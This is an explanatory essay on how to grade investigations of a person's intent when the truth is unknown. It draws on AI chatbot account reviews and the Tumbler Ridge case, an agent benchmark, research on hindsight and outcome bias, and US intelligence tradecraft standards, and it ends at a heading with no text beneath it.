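# Judging the quality of an investigation when the ground truth is unknown

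## What is being judged when an investigator looks into someone's intent?

An investigator looking into intent tries to establish what a person meant to do, such as whether a threat was serious or whether someone who wrote a fake bank email was a thief or a security tester. Police, courts and intelligence agencies have long done this work, and the companies that run AI chatbots now do it too, partly with AI systems. The ground truth is what the person actually intended. The investigator, who may be a person or an AI agent, gathers evidence and reaches a verdict. A grader, who may also be a person or an AI model, scores the investigator's work. The grader usually has no better access to the ground truth than the investigator had.

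OpenAI's review of ChatGPT accounts is one example. *Our commitment to community safety*, which OpenAI posted on 28 April 2026, describes the stages of that review. Software first scans what users write and how accounts behave, using classifiers (models trained to sort text into categories), reasoning models, blocklists and tools that match files against known harmful ones. An outside complaint can also start a review, according to *Transparency & content moderation*, a policy page OpenAI updated in May 2026.

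Trained staff then read the flagged exchange alongside the surrounding conversation and any pattern in the account's behaviour over time. OpenAI says this step is needed because automated systems may pick up signals "without fully capturing intent or nuance". The reviewer can dismiss the case, ban the account along with the user's other accounts, or escalate. The small share of cases with signs of serious real-world harm goes on to a deeper investigation, in which staff assess the level of risk against structured criteria. If the conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk to other people, OpenAI notifies the police. It keeps the criteria for referral flexible, because a user may be dangerous without having specified a target, a weapon and a date, and it consults mental health and behavioural experts on difficult cases. Users can appeal against a ban, and OpenAI restores access if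 the appeal succeeds. In October 2026 it announced some milder measures. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat in which someone seems fixated on violence. OpenAI may pause an account after several such endings.

Reviewers in this procedure answer two questions. The first is whether the user broke OpenAI's rules, which they can usually tell from the conversation itself. The second is whether the user may go on to hurt somebody, which the conversation can't fully settle. An appeal doesn't settle it either, because people who meant harm have as much reason to appeal as people who didn't, and a successful appeal means only that OpenAI changed its mind, perhaps because the user added information.

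### Why intent is hard to confirm

Often nobody finds out what the user intended. OpenAI writes that most enforcement stays between the company and the user, so when a user is banned, they leave and their intent stays unknown. Referrals to the police should produce more information, but little of it has become public. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the company did not disclose how many referrals had led to arrests or charges.

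A reviewer at one company sees only part of what a person does. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), a report on scams and other abuse, describes a fraud network that approached American men in the medical professions by replying to their social media posts about golf. The scammers used ChatGPT to write such messages. A friendly reply about golf looks innocent, and the evidence that it was the start of a fraud was on other platforms, in what the scammers did next.

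Sometimes a user's intent becomes clear only long after an investigator has judged it. At Tumbler Ridge in Canada, a user whose account OpenAI had already banned went on to commit a mass shooting. In other cases, intent is still unclear months after an arrest. *Ele contou ao ChatGPT que queria matar o filho e foi preso* (Diniz, 2026) describes a 36-year-old farmer in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo who exchanged messages with ChatGPT for about two months. In one message, he wrote that he had offered someone 50,000 to kill both him and his eight-year-old son. In another, he asked where his wish to kill people came from. OpenAI alerted the FBI, which alerted the Brazilian authorities, and police arrested the man on 19 June 2026, one day before they believe he planned to act. A court released him after 54 days because the police inquiry was taking too long.

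The farmer denies that he meant to harm his son, and his lawyer says he was talking nonsense to a chatbot. But the head of the cybercrime unit told reporters that the search of the man's property had corroborated everything the platform supplied, according to BBC News Mundo's *Peligrosa consulta hecha a Chatgpt provocó que la Policía lo detuviera* (2026). That seems too strong. Officers found four bottles of unidentified substances and a knotted rope, and they took the rope as a possible sign of suicidal intent, which is different from a plan to kill a child. The man's phone may be better evidence, since it could show whether he ever contacted a hired killer, but by mid-September the police were still examining it and prosecutors had brought no charges. The lawyer also complains, Rijo reports, that OpenAI handed over only his client's messages and left out ChatGPT's replies, so readers can't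 tell what he was responding to. The arrest, however justified, also prevented investigators from seeing what he would have done the next day, which would have been further evidence of his intent.

Intent also changes over time, and the messages span two months. A man who wonders in one message why he wants to kill, and claims in another to have tried to hire a killer, may have intended to kill one week and not the next, so the question of whether he intended it may have no single answer. A verdict on intent needs to specify a date, and a later change of mind, in either direction, does not show that the earlier verdict was wrong.

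Even a complete record might not settle an argument about someone's intent, as the American case of Gilberto Valle suggests. Valle, a New York City police officer, told strangers on a fetish website that he wanted to kidnap, kill and eat women he knew. Prosecutors said he was serious, but he said it was fantasy role-play. According to the trial court's opinion in *United States v. Valle* (2014), the issue was whether he and his correspondents had made a genuine agreement to kidnap and had the specific intent to do it. A jury found that they had. The trial judge, Paul Gardephe, threw out the kidnapping conviction as unsupported by the evidence, and an appeals court agreed with him by two votes to one, as Courthouse News reported. Writing for the appeals court in *United States v. Valle*, Parker (2015) called it a case about "the line between fantasy and criminal intent".

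Jurors and judges read the same chats and disagreed about what they meant. Even the final ruling is not ground truth about what Valle had in mind, because the courts decided only that a rational jury could not find intent beyond reasonable doubt. An investigator outside a courtroom can also report that the evidence does not settle the question (an indeterminate verdict).

### An invented case

A small invented case is easier to use for comparing methods than a real one, because people dispute the facts of real cases as well as the methods. The case here concerns phishing, which means sending people a message that seems to come from a bank or an employer so that they type their passwords into a fake page. Some companies pay to have harmless phishing emails sent to their own staff to see who falls for them, so the same materials can be used for a crime or a legitimate job.

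An account asks an AI model for a copy of a bank's login page and for an email written in the bank's name. The user says that this is an authorised phishing test. The investigator considers three hypotheses: the user is preparing a fraud, the user is carrying out authorised security testing, or the user is a student who is curious about how such attacks work. The investigator finds three pieces of evidence:

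- the user's own claim of authorisation
- a recipient list, on which the addresses lie outside the supposed employer
- payment for the account by a verified company card

The user never confesses, and no victim or employer comes forward.

### What a grader can score

Suppose that the investigator in this case concludes "fraud" and closes the account. A grader could be scoring any of three things.

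The first thing being judged is how the investigator gathered evidence, such as whether they opened the recipient list, found out who was paying, or asked the user for a letter of authorisation. The second is what they inferred from the evidence. An investigator may have found the list and the payment card but misread them, or focused on one and forgotten the other. The third is the verdict and the action that follows from it. The same verdict can lead to different actions, because an action also depends on how bad each possible mistake would be. Two investigators may think fraud equally likely, yet one closes the account and the other sends a warning because they disagree about how bad it would be to cut off an honest tester. A grader who marks one of them down for the action is judging their priorities, not how well they read the evidence.

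Researchers have begun to score these parts separately in AI agents. *Do Web Agents Investigate Before They Decide?* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) introduces MIRAGE, a set of 750 test tasks in which an agent moderates a forum, rules on refunds and suspected fraud in an online shop, or reviews edits to Wikipedia. The information the agent sees first often points to the wrong action, and the agent has to find the page with the decisive evidence. For instance, a refund request may look fraudulent until the agent opens the order history.

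Each run receives three scores. Investigation accuracy is the fraction of the required pages that the agent visited. For reasoning accuracy, a separate AI model scores the agent's stated reasoning from 0 to 1 by comparing it with the known facts and the correct verdict. Decision accuracy is 1 for the best action, 0.8 for an acceptable substitute (flagging and watching a suspicious order when the best action was to deny it), and 0 for anything else.

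The scores for decisions and reasoning differ a good deal. On the forum tasks, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 70.7% for its decisions and only 28.0% for its reasoning. It reached many of those decisions without a sound account of the evidence, which the decision score alone would not reveal. There is no obvious reason to expect it to decide as well on other kinds of cases.

But all three scores depend on an answer key. Sakib and colleagues wrote the tasks, so they knew which pages mattered, which facts were true and which action was best. The phishing account has no answer key. Before a grader can score anything, someone has to argue for what a competent search would have covered and how much a company card should count as evidence.

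### Outcome, process, reliability and validity

Outcome grading scores an investigation by whether its verdict proved right. If the phishing user later pleaded guilty to fraud, an investigator who had said "fraud" would get full marks, even if they had acted on a hunch without opening the recipient list.

Process grading scores an investigation by how the investigator gathered, weighed and reported the evidence, whatever the outcome. An investigator who checked the list and the card, and reported that the authorisation rested on the user's word alone, would score well even if the user had fooled everyone.

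A process grader can start work on the day the report is finished and never needs to learn the ground truth, which is the main appeal of grading the process when the question is intent. But someone still has to show that the score deserves trust, and that is difficult when the ground truth is unknown.

Part of that is reliability, the degree to which repeated or independent gradings of the same work give the same score. Sakib and colleagues tested this for the AI model that marked their agents' reasoning. They had people mark 100 of the same cases, and the two sets of marks had a high correlation of 0.92, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell in perfect step. Correlation alone can overstate agreement, since a model that marked every case 0.2 too low would still correlate perfectly with the humans. They therefore also reported kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and was also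 high, at 0.87.

Validity is the degree to which a score measures what it is meant to measure, and a reliable score can lack it. On the same benchmark's Wikipedia tasks, nearly every model scored close to 30% for investigation. A program computed that score by comparing web addresses, so rerunning it on the same logs would give the same result. But the page on which each task opened loaded automatically and could count as one of the required pages, so an agent could earn points without investigating anything. Sakib and colleagues concluded that most of the 30% came from this.

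Validity also depends on what the score is for. A process score might measure diligence very well and still be a poor guide to whether the verdict was true, since a diligent investigator can be deceived and a careless one can guess well. Evaluators can check a score against diligence if they agree on what careful work looks like, but to check it against truth they also need at least some cases in which the intent eventually became known.

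## Why not wait for the outcome and grade by that?

Sometimes the truth about a user becomes known, and a grader can then check whether the investigator was right. Graders who go by the outcome don't have to agree on what a careful search looks like, and they can't reward an investigator for paperwork. The shooting at Tumbler Ridge, a small mining town in British Columbia, is the best-known case in which an AI company reviewed a user and later learned what she went on to do.

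### The Tumbler Ridge case

In June 2025 OpenAI's software flagged a ChatGPT account, and human reviewers considered whether the user had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not tell the police. On 10 February 2026 the user, who was 18, killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then killed five children and an educator at the local secondary school before killing herself. The B.C. government (2026) put the number of wounded at 27.

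OpenAI's vice president of global policy wrote to Canada's minister for AI on 26 February that, based on what the company could see in June 2025, it "did not identify credible and imminent planning", which was its threshold for a referral (O'Leary, 2026). She wrote that OpenAI had since adopted more flexible criteria and would refer the account under them if it discovered it today. She also disclosed that the user had opened a second account, which OpenAI found only after the attacker's name became public, even though it has a system for catching banned users who return.

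It is unclear when the criteria changed. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had begun refining them with outside experts "several months ago", and the company did not answer when reporters asked for a date, according to Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today*. If the new criteria were in force before the attack, OpenAI had a rule that called for a referral and did not apply it to an account it had already banned. That would be a fault in the process even if the user had never hurt anyone.

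OpenAI has admitted all of this, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, has apologised for not alerting the police. Families of victims sued in April 2026, accusing OpenAI's leaders of keeping quiet because a report would have exposed how much talk of violence there is on ChatGPT, according to Reuters' *Families of Canadian mass shooting victims sue OpenAI, CEO Altman* (2026). Thirty more complaints followed in September. According to Bond's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026), the plaintiffs say that OpenAI's investigators judged the user a credible threat and recommended telling the police, and that the public relations team overruled them. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that the head of that team had been involved, and denied that public relations played any part. In the statements Bond quotes, he does not say whether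 the investigators had recommended telling the police.

British Columbia filed its own suit in September 2026. The province also alleges that leaders refused a recommendation to refer, and it argues that one phone call to the police could have prevented the attack. No court has tested these claims (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). The claim about the call is especially hard to assess because the police already knew the household. They had visited several times over the user's mental health, and within the previous two years they had seized guns from the home and later returned them to their lawful owner. A warning about violent chats might have kept the guns out of the house, or it might only have led to another visit.

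Even the attack does not show that the verdict of June 2025 was wrong, since the user may have formed her plan in the eight months that followed. If OpenAI did make a mistake, reviewers may have misread the chats, read them correctly but applied too high a threshold, or recommended a referral that managers refused. Each fault would need a different remedy, and a grader cannot tell from the outcome alone which one occurred.

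### The argument over reporting

David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, responded to the case by calling for a national minimum threshold for reporting. He argues that companies can't be trusted to set their own thresholds when they suffer no consequences for missing them. Giansante, in *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada’s AI Accountability Gap*, makes a legal argument for a duty to report. She points out that banks have to flag transactions linked to money laundering, and health professionals have to report patients they believe pose a serious threat. She expects AI companies to keep favouring inaction as long as reporting is voluntary.

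The law professor Michael Geist disagrees, warning in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* that a low threshold could expose users to police investigations "or worse" and encourage companies to watch their users more closely. The same duty would presumably extend to emails, text messages and documents stored online, because technology companies handle almost everything people write. He would rather make companies publish their criteria and the number of reports they make.

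Geist also writes that OpenAI should be judged on its processes and on whether it followed them. This is a weak form of process grading if it only checks whether a company obeyed its own rules. According to O'Leary, OpenAI followed its rules in June 2025 and has since replaced them.

Neither side can say how many harmless people would be reported to the police at a given threshold. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026. It says they are helping to disrupt violent plots, and in support it linked to two news reports, one about the Brazilian farmer and the other about a cyberstalking case in Florida. But Rijo points out that OpenAI gave no figure for any earlier quarter and did not say how many users or conversations the referrals came from. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, but it has not said which figures the reports will include.

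### How knowing the outcome distorts the grade

Outsiders may soon be able to grade the Tumbler Ridge review using much of the evidence that the reviewers had. OpenAI asked a US court to keep the attacker's chats sealed, but in December 2026 a federal judge ordered their release with most of the redactions removed, according to The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026). Unlike the reviewers, outsiders will know about the shooting, and experiments suggest that they will struggle to set that knowledge aside.

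*Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (Fischhoff, 1975) reports the classic experiment on this. Students read a short account of an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, then estimated the probability of each of four possible endings. Fischhoff did not tell one group how the war ended, and he told each of the other groups that a different one of the four endings had happened.

Students who didn't know the outcome gave a British victory a probability of 34% on average, while those who believed that the British had won gave it 57%. The corresponding figures for a Gurkha victory were 21% and 38%. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have done without knowing the ending, and they still gave that ending too high a probability. This tendency to overestimate how predictable an event was after learning what happened is called hindsight bias.

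Knowing the ending also changed which facts in the account the students considered relevant. This is a problem for process grading, because the grader has to say how much weight each piece of evidence deserved. A grader who knows about a shooting will probably give a passage about guns more weight than it seemed to deserve in June 2025, when it came from one of a great many violent conversations.

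Outcome bias is the separate error of marking a decision down because it turned out badly, even when the grader knows everything the decision maker knew. *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) describes a 55-year-old man with heart disease whose doctor had to decide whether to operate. The operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. The doctor went ahead. The man recovered in one version and died in another, and the two versions were otherwise the same.

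Twenty students rated this decision and others like it on a scale from −3 (wrong and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly right). They rated the same decisions higher when the patient did well, even though they were told of the 8% risk both times. Those who were asked said that outcomes should not affect such ratings. The sample was small, but Aiyer and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with 692 people online and found a larger effect.

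Professional graders make the same mistake. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care*, asked 112 anaesthetists to judge the care in 21 real cases in which a patient was injured. They wrote a second version of each case, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. The share of reviewers who called the care appropriate fell by 31 percentage points when the injury was changed from temporary to permanent, and rose by 28 points when it was changed from permanent to temporary.

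*Determinations of Negligence and the Hindsight Bias* (LaBine and LaBine, 1996) reports an experiment closer to the Tumbler Ridge case. Members of the public read about a therapist treating a potentially dangerous patient. The therapist did the same things in every version, but readers were more likely to find negligence when the patient later became violent.

OpenAI's statement that it would now refer the account to the police is open to the same doubt, because the people who reached that view knew about the attack. In a fairer test, reviewers who don't recognise the account would apply the new criteria to it, mixed in with several hundred others that OpenAI flagged at about the same time. The test would also show how many of the other users OpenAI would refer under those criteria.

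### How much one missed attacker shows

A grader free of both biases would still learn little from a single case. Suppose that 10 out of 100,000 flagged accounts belong to future attackers. A sound review process fails to refer 20% of attackers, and a poor one 50%. A grader picks one of the ten attackers at random and finds that the process missed them. A miss is 0.5 ÷ 0.2 = 2.5 times as likely under the poor process as under the sound one, so this miss is only weak evidence that the process is poor.

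A grader who had thought a sound process and a poor one equally likely should now put the chance that the process is poor at 2.5 ÷ 3.5, or 71%. If the grader instead started with good reason to think the process was sound, say at odds of 4 to 1, the chance that it is sound is still 62%.

Even 2.5 to 1 is too high for a case like Tumbler Ridge, because people heard about that attacker through a miss: OpenAI had not reported her and she went on to kill. She was not a random pick from all attackers. With ten attackers to find, a sound process will miss at least one 89% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰), and a poor process 99.9% of the time. The fact that at least one attacker was missed therefore favours "poor" by only about 1.1 to 1. A grader would learn more from how many attackers the process missed and how many it caught.

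The table shows how many attackers it would take to tell the two processes apart. The rule for each sample size is to call the process poor if it misses at least a certain number of attackers.

| Attackers checked | Misses needed to call the process poor | Chance of calling a sound process poor | Chance of calling a poor process sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 20% | 50% |
| 10 | 4 | 12% | 17% |
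| 28 | 10 | 4% | 4% |

Getting both errors below 5% takes 28 attackers, who would come from about 280,000 flagged accounts. Someone would also have to find out about all 28, including those the process caught in time. This comparison is easy because the poor process is so much worse. Telling a process that misses 20% of attackers from one that misses 30% would take about 200 attackers, who would come from about two million flagged accounts.

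Counting misses also ignores the other 99,990 accounts. A process that referred everybody to the police would never miss an attacker, so a grader has to count false alarms too. These are hard to count, even though they are much more common than attackers, because somebody has to establish that each user was harmless, and a referral can make that impossible.

### Outcomes that the decision hides

Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem*. Their main example is bail, where a judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial, partly by predicting whether the defendant will turn up in court. Only releasing the defendant shows whether the prediction was right, because nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have turned up. The outcomes on record therefore come only from defendants whom some judge thought safe enough to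 release.

Lakkaraju and colleagues warn against filling the gap by assuming that jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones with similar records. Judges also respond to things that nobody writes down, such as how a defendant behaves in court, so a judge may have a good reason to jail only one of two defendants who look identical on paper.

"The Selective Labels Problem" proposes a partial solution called contraction, which works when some judges are more lenient than others and all of them receive similar cases. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict one releases 70. To test an algorithm against the strict judge, a researcher starts with the lenient judge's 90, whose outcomes are all known, and removes the 20 whom the algorithm rates as most risky. The researcher then counts how many of the remaining 70 failed to appear in court and compares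 that with the number among the strict judge's 70. This comparison doesn't require guessing what a jailed defendant would have done.

A company could try the same thing with its account reviewers if it assigned cases at random and some reviewers referred fewer users than others. It would work better for common offences such as spam than for mass shootings, because a lenient reviewer might go a whole career without missing an attacker.

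Police referrals are also harder to grade than bail decisions. If officers visit a user and nothing happens afterwards, they may have prevented an attack, or the user may never have planned one. If a company counts all these cases as successes, it will credit itself for reporting harmless people, but if it counts them all as false alarms, it will penalize itself for the attacks it prevented. An arrest doesn't settle whether the user planned an attack either, because it may rest largely on the same chats that led to the referral, as the Brazilian farmer's case shows.

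Even when a company takes no action, it learns of only some outcomes. OpenAI discovered the Tumbler Ridge attacker's second account because her name was in the news. If a user whom reviewers dismissed later beats up a neighbour, the company will probably never connect the assault to the account. A record of known outcomes will therefore overrepresent crimes that make the news.

### Do people investigate better when they answer for results?

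Grades also affect how people work. Investigators may behave differently if they expect to be graded on the outcome rather than the process, and psychologists have compared the two.

Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed the early research in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* and concluded that accountability often fails to improve people's thinking. People who know what their audience wants to hear tend to move towards it, and those who have already committed themselves tend to defend what they said. Accountability helps most when people learn about it before they form an opinion and don't know the audience's views. It also helps most when the audience is well informed, cares about accuracy, has a legitimate reason to ask, and is more interested in how people reached their judgment than in the result.

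*Deescalation Strategies* (Simonson and Staw, 1992) reports one of the experiments behind this view. Students chose which of two beers a company should promote, learned that their choice had sold badly, and then divided up a further budget. Those who expected to be graded on how they made the decision put less new money into the failing beer than those who expected to be graded on the results. Similarly, an investigator who has called a user a fraudster and will be judged on that verdict has a reason to keep defending it when contrary evidence arrives.

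Later experiments were more favorable to outcome accountability. In *The Effects of Process and Outcome Accountability on Judgment Process and Performance* (De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011), people made predictions from several clues. Having to account for their process helped them when each clue added separately to the answer, but not when the meaning of one clue depended on the others. Judgments of intent often involve clues that depend on each other in this way. In the invented phishing case, a verified company card is reassuring if the people on the recipient list work for that company, but if they don't, it may be a sign that the card was stolen.

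The largest test favoured grading by outcomes. In *Accountability and Adaptive Performance under Uncertainty* (2017), Chang, Atanasov and colleagues randomly assigned more than a thousand people in a forecasting tournament to be held accountable for their accuracy, for how well they reasoned, for both, or, in the control group, for neither. The forecasters spent ten months giving probabilities for world events.

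Forecasters held accountable for their accuracy were more accurate than those held accountable for their reasoning, and the gap grew over the ten months. But accountability for reasoning made forecasters better at sharing what they knew, so other people who read their explanations forecast more accurately. Forecasters held accountable for both were more accurate than the reasoning group and shared knowledge better than the accuracy group.

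These results are good evidence that outcome accountability can work, but the tournament was unusually well suited to it. Forecasters answered many questions and learned the correct answer to each one, whatever they had predicted, so they could notice which habits led to mistakes. A reviewer at an AI company may judge hundreds of accounts and never learn the truth about any of them. Outcome accountability would then mean long periods without feedback, followed by blame for a disaster. An obvious way for the reviewer to stay safe would be to refer everyone who looks at all worrying.

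### When outcomes should still count

Outcomes should count heavily in the grade when there are many of them, they arrive soon, and they become known regardless of what the investigator decided. Some fraud work nearly meets these conditions. If a bank lets a suspicious payment through and it turns out to be theft, the customer will often report it within weeks. The bank doesn't automatically learn whether the payments it blocked were thefts, but it can find out in some cases by asking customers whether they made the payment.

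When outcomes are scarce, a company can collect more by investigating a random sample of the cases its reviewers dismissed. A second team might spend a day on each account instead of a few minutes. The team still wouldn't learn what the user intended, but it would find some mistakes before anyone got hurt. Because the sample is random, those mistakes would be more typical than the ones that reach the news. The sample should be small, because the investigations would intrude on people who have probably done nothing wrong.

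A single disaster is still a good reason to examine the process, as long as the grade depends on what the examination finds. The second account at Tumbler Ridge, for example, is a reason to examine OpenAI's system for catching returning users. OpenAI could have tested that system at any time by having staff open new accounts after a ban and counting how many it caught. A poor result would be a fault whether or not any of the returning users was dangerous.

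Anyone who examines a disaster should also examine similar cases that did not end in disaster. A close look at almost any investigation will find lapses such as an unread message or a hurried note. If graders review only cases that ended in a death, they will blame these lapses for the death, even though the same lapses may be just as common in cases where nobody died.

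## What standards do intelligence agencies grade analysis against?

Process grading needs a list of what counts as good work, preferably one agreed on before anything went wrong. US intelligence agencies have had one since 2007. Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203) contains the tradecraft standards (rules of good analysis) that every agency's reports have to meet. Intelligence analysts have much the same problem as the investigator of the phishing account, because they often write about what foreign leaders intend and may never learn whether they were right.

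### Where the standards came from

Two failures led to the directive. The agencies did not piece together the warnings before the attacks of 11 September 2001, and in 2002 they told the government that Iraq had stocks of chemical and biological weapons, which inspectors could not find after the invasion. The claim that Iraq had mobile laboratories for germ weapons came largely from one defector, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. Readers of the finished assessment could not tell how much of it depended on him.

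Congress responded with the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004, which created the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) to oversee the agencies. One of its provisions, now in the US Code as *Assignment of responsibilities relating to analytic integrity*, requires the director to appoint someone to review finished reports regularly. The reviewer may supervise analysis in general but may not help produce any particular report. The reviewer should check whether the analysts used all available intelligence, described how reliable their sources were, expressed uncertainty properly, separated evidence from assumptions and considered alternatives.

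According to *Benchmarking Best Practices* (Bishop, 2024), a paper from the intelligence agencies' university, the act contained four tradecraft standards. ODNI expanded the list to eight when it issued ICD 203 in 2007, and to nine when it rewrote the directive in 2015.

The 2015 version, with two later amendments, appears to be still in force in late 2026. ODNI's archived list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, still included it in July 2026, with a notice that all such policies were under review. The US *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) requires agencies to hold separate training on ICD 203 "or any successor directive", so the training will continue if ODNI replaces the directive.

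### The nine standards

ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), the text of the directive, begins with four general requirements: analysis should be objective, independent of politics, timely and informed by all available sources. It then lists nine tradecraft standards, which analysts know by one-word names. Raters score analysis against these nine.

1. Sourcing. The analyst should identify the sources and explain how far to trust them. A grader looks for comments on each source's access, motives, possible bias and age, and on whether somebody may be planting false information. It helps to point out which sources matter most to the main judgments.
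2. Uncertainty. The grader checks that the analyst has stated how likely each major judgment is, how confident they are in its basis, and why any doubt remains. The reason might be old information or a gap in what the agency knows.
3. Distinguishing. Readers should be able to tell intelligence from assumptions and from judgments. When an argument depends on an assumption, the analyst should state it and explain what would follow if it were wrong.
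4. Alternatives. A grader looks for other plausible explanations and an assessment of each. This matters most when the uncertainty is large or when an unlikely event would have serious consequences.
5. Relevance. The analyst should address what the reader needs to know and what the findings imply, but agencies do not recommend policies.
6. Logic. The main message should come first, and the evidence should support it. The grader also looks for contradictions and for significant contrary evidence that the analyst has left out.
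7. Consistency. If the agency has written about the topic before, the analyst should explain whether its view has changed and what new information or reasoning changed it. Boilerplate earns no credit.
8. Accuracy. Analysts should make the most accurate judgments that their information allows, and state them precisely. They should not avoid a hard question for fear of being wrong.
9. Visual. The grader considers whether a map, chart or table would have conveyed something better than text, and whether any that the analyst included are clear.

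Some of these standards matter little in an investigation of one user. A chart would add nothing to a report on the phishing account, and consistency matters only if somebody has reviewed the account before.

### Likelihood and confidence

Without a shared scale, one reader may take "likely" to mean 55% and another 90%. ODNI therefore requires analysts who express a probability in words to use one of two sets of terms:

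| First set | Second set | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| almost no chance | remote | 1–5% |
| very unlikely | highly improbable | 5–20% |
| unlikely | improbable | 20–45% |
| roughly even chance | roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| likely | probable | 55–80% |
| very likely | highly probable | 80–95% |
| almost certain | nearly certain | 95–99% |

Analysts who mix the two sets of terms have to add a note explaining that they mean the same thing. The scale runs from 1% to 99%, so it has no term for certainty. Some terms cover a wide range, such as "likely", which means 55% to 80%. A company deciding whether to close an account might well act differently at 55% than at 80%.

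Analysts' confidence in a judgment depends on the grounds for it, not on how likely the event is. Someone who has examined a coin can have high confidence that the chance of heads is 50%. An investigator who knows almost nothing about a user might also put the chance of fraud at 50%, but with low confidence, because one new document could change the figure a lot. ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. A reader who sees "we have high confidence that fraud is likely" could easily think that fraud is almost certain.

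ODNI wrote these rules for events, but the same words work for a state of mind such as intent if readers treat the percentage as the investigator's degree of belief in a hypothesis.

### How raters turn the standards into scores

ODNI has a separate guide for scoring reports, which it has not published. Tim van Gelder, who worked on a University of Melbourne project to improve intelligence reports, describes the 26-page guide in a blog post. For each standard, a rater chooses Poor (0), Fair (1), Good (2) or Excellent (3) and adds written comments. Accuracy instead has three levels, without numbers. Two raters assess each report and agree on a joint evaluation, a third rater checks it, and the scores go into a database. The raters are supposed to make allowances for a report's length, purpose and deadline.

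ODNI's raters assess a sample of reports from every agency. ODNI briefs Congress on the findings each year and circulates the best reports as training examples. Each agency must also run its own reviews using the same standards. Bishop describes a team of editors at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency who labelled each correction to a draft with the standard behind it. The editors thought this might make analysts more willing to accept corrections, but Bishop reports no test of the idea.

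Scores may also affect careers. In 2022 Congress told agencies to report how they consider compliance with the standards when they decide on pay, bonuses and promotions. Basing those decisions on compliance is a form of process accountability, which produced less accurate forecasts than outcome accountability in the forecasting tournament.

Analysts who think a report breaks the standards can complain to an ombuds. Under ODNI's original 2015 directive, the ombuds also headed the group that wrote the scoring guide. A December 2022 amendment bars the ombuds from holding any other post at ODNI.

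It matters who grades the analysis, especially when the fault is political bias. The CIA retracted a number of reports after the President's Intelligence Advisory Board reviewed hundreds from the past decade. The agency released three of the reports as examples of analysis that was not independent of "a particular audience, agenda, or policy viewpoint", a phrase that also appears in ICD 203. One was about women who promote white extremism, and another was about LGBT activists in the Middle East and North Africa. The president appoints the board's members, so they are not neutral judges of whether analysis is political, though the reports may still have been poor.

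### Two reports on the phishing account

Suppose two investigators examine the phishing account and have the same three pieces of evidence. The first writes:

> The user is clearly preparing a fraud. They asked for a copy of a bank's login page and an email in the bank's name, and the addresses on their recipient list do not belong to the employer they claim to be testing. Criminals often pretend to be security testers. We assess with high confidence that the user is likely to steal passwords if the account stays open.

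The second writes:

> The user is likely preparing a fraud. The best evidence is the recipient list in the user's own files, which has no addresses belonging to the employer whose staff the user claims to be testing. A verified company card paid for the account, which points towards authorised testing, but we do not know whether the company approved the payment. We have only the user's word for the authorisation, and a fraudster would say the same. We therefore think authorised testing is unlikely. The user is very unlikely to be a curious student, because a student would hardly need a recipient list or have a company card. Our confidence is low because we have not contacted the employer. We would change our judgment if the employer confirmed the test and explained the outside addresses.

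The official guide is secret, so the scores below are only a reasonable reading of the directive.

| Standard | First report | Second report |
|---|---|---|
| Sourcing | 1 | 2 |
| Uncertainty | 0 | 3 |
| Alternatives | 1 | 3 |
| Logic | 1 | 3 |

On sourcing, the first investigator doesn't say where the list came from and gives no source for the remark about criminals. The second investigator explains which evidence matters most and why the user's claims are weak evidence, but loses a point for not explaining how anyone verified the card.

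The first investigator's treatment of uncertainty is the worst part of the report. The investigator says fraud is "clearly" under way but calls the theft that should follow only "likely", and the sentence about theft also breaks the rule against combining likelihood and confidence in one sentence. The second investigator states likelihood and confidence separately, gives a reason for the low confidence and names a finding that would change the verdict.

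The first investigator mentions authorised testing only to dismiss it and never considers the student, while the second assesses both. A grader can also check whether the second investigator's likelihoods are consistent. Probabilities of 65% for fraud, 25% for testing and 10% for a student would match the three terms and add up to 100%. If the investigator had called both fraud and testing "likely", those two alone would have added up to at least 110%.

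The first report's logic is also weak. It leaves out the company card, which is the main evidence against fraud. The request for a login page proves little, because an honest tester would also need one and would also claim to be a tester.

Both investigators conclude that the user is probably a fraudster. If the user is an honest tester, the reports are equally wrong, though readers of the second would have had more warning.

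### Why accuracy has to wait

When the investigator finishes the report, nobody knows whether the verdict is true, so raters applying the accuracy standard can only check whether the judgment is clear enough to test later.

The three levels for accuracy are Unclear, Conditioned and Unconditioned. Going by these names, "this account may pose a risk" would be unclear, because almost nothing could prove it wrong. "If the employer has never heard of the user, this is fraud" would be conditioned. "The user is likely preparing a fraud" would be unconditioned, the highest level, even if it turned out to be false.

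ODNI writes that clarity "permits assessment for accuracy when all necessary information is available". That information arrives on a known date for an election forecast, but it may never arrive for a verdict about a user's intent. Even a confession from the user would show little about whether a single judgment of "likely" was sound, since such judgments should be wrong 20% to 45% of the time. A grader would need to know the truth about many users to check whether an investigator's "likely" judgments are wrong that often.

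### Objections to the rating scale

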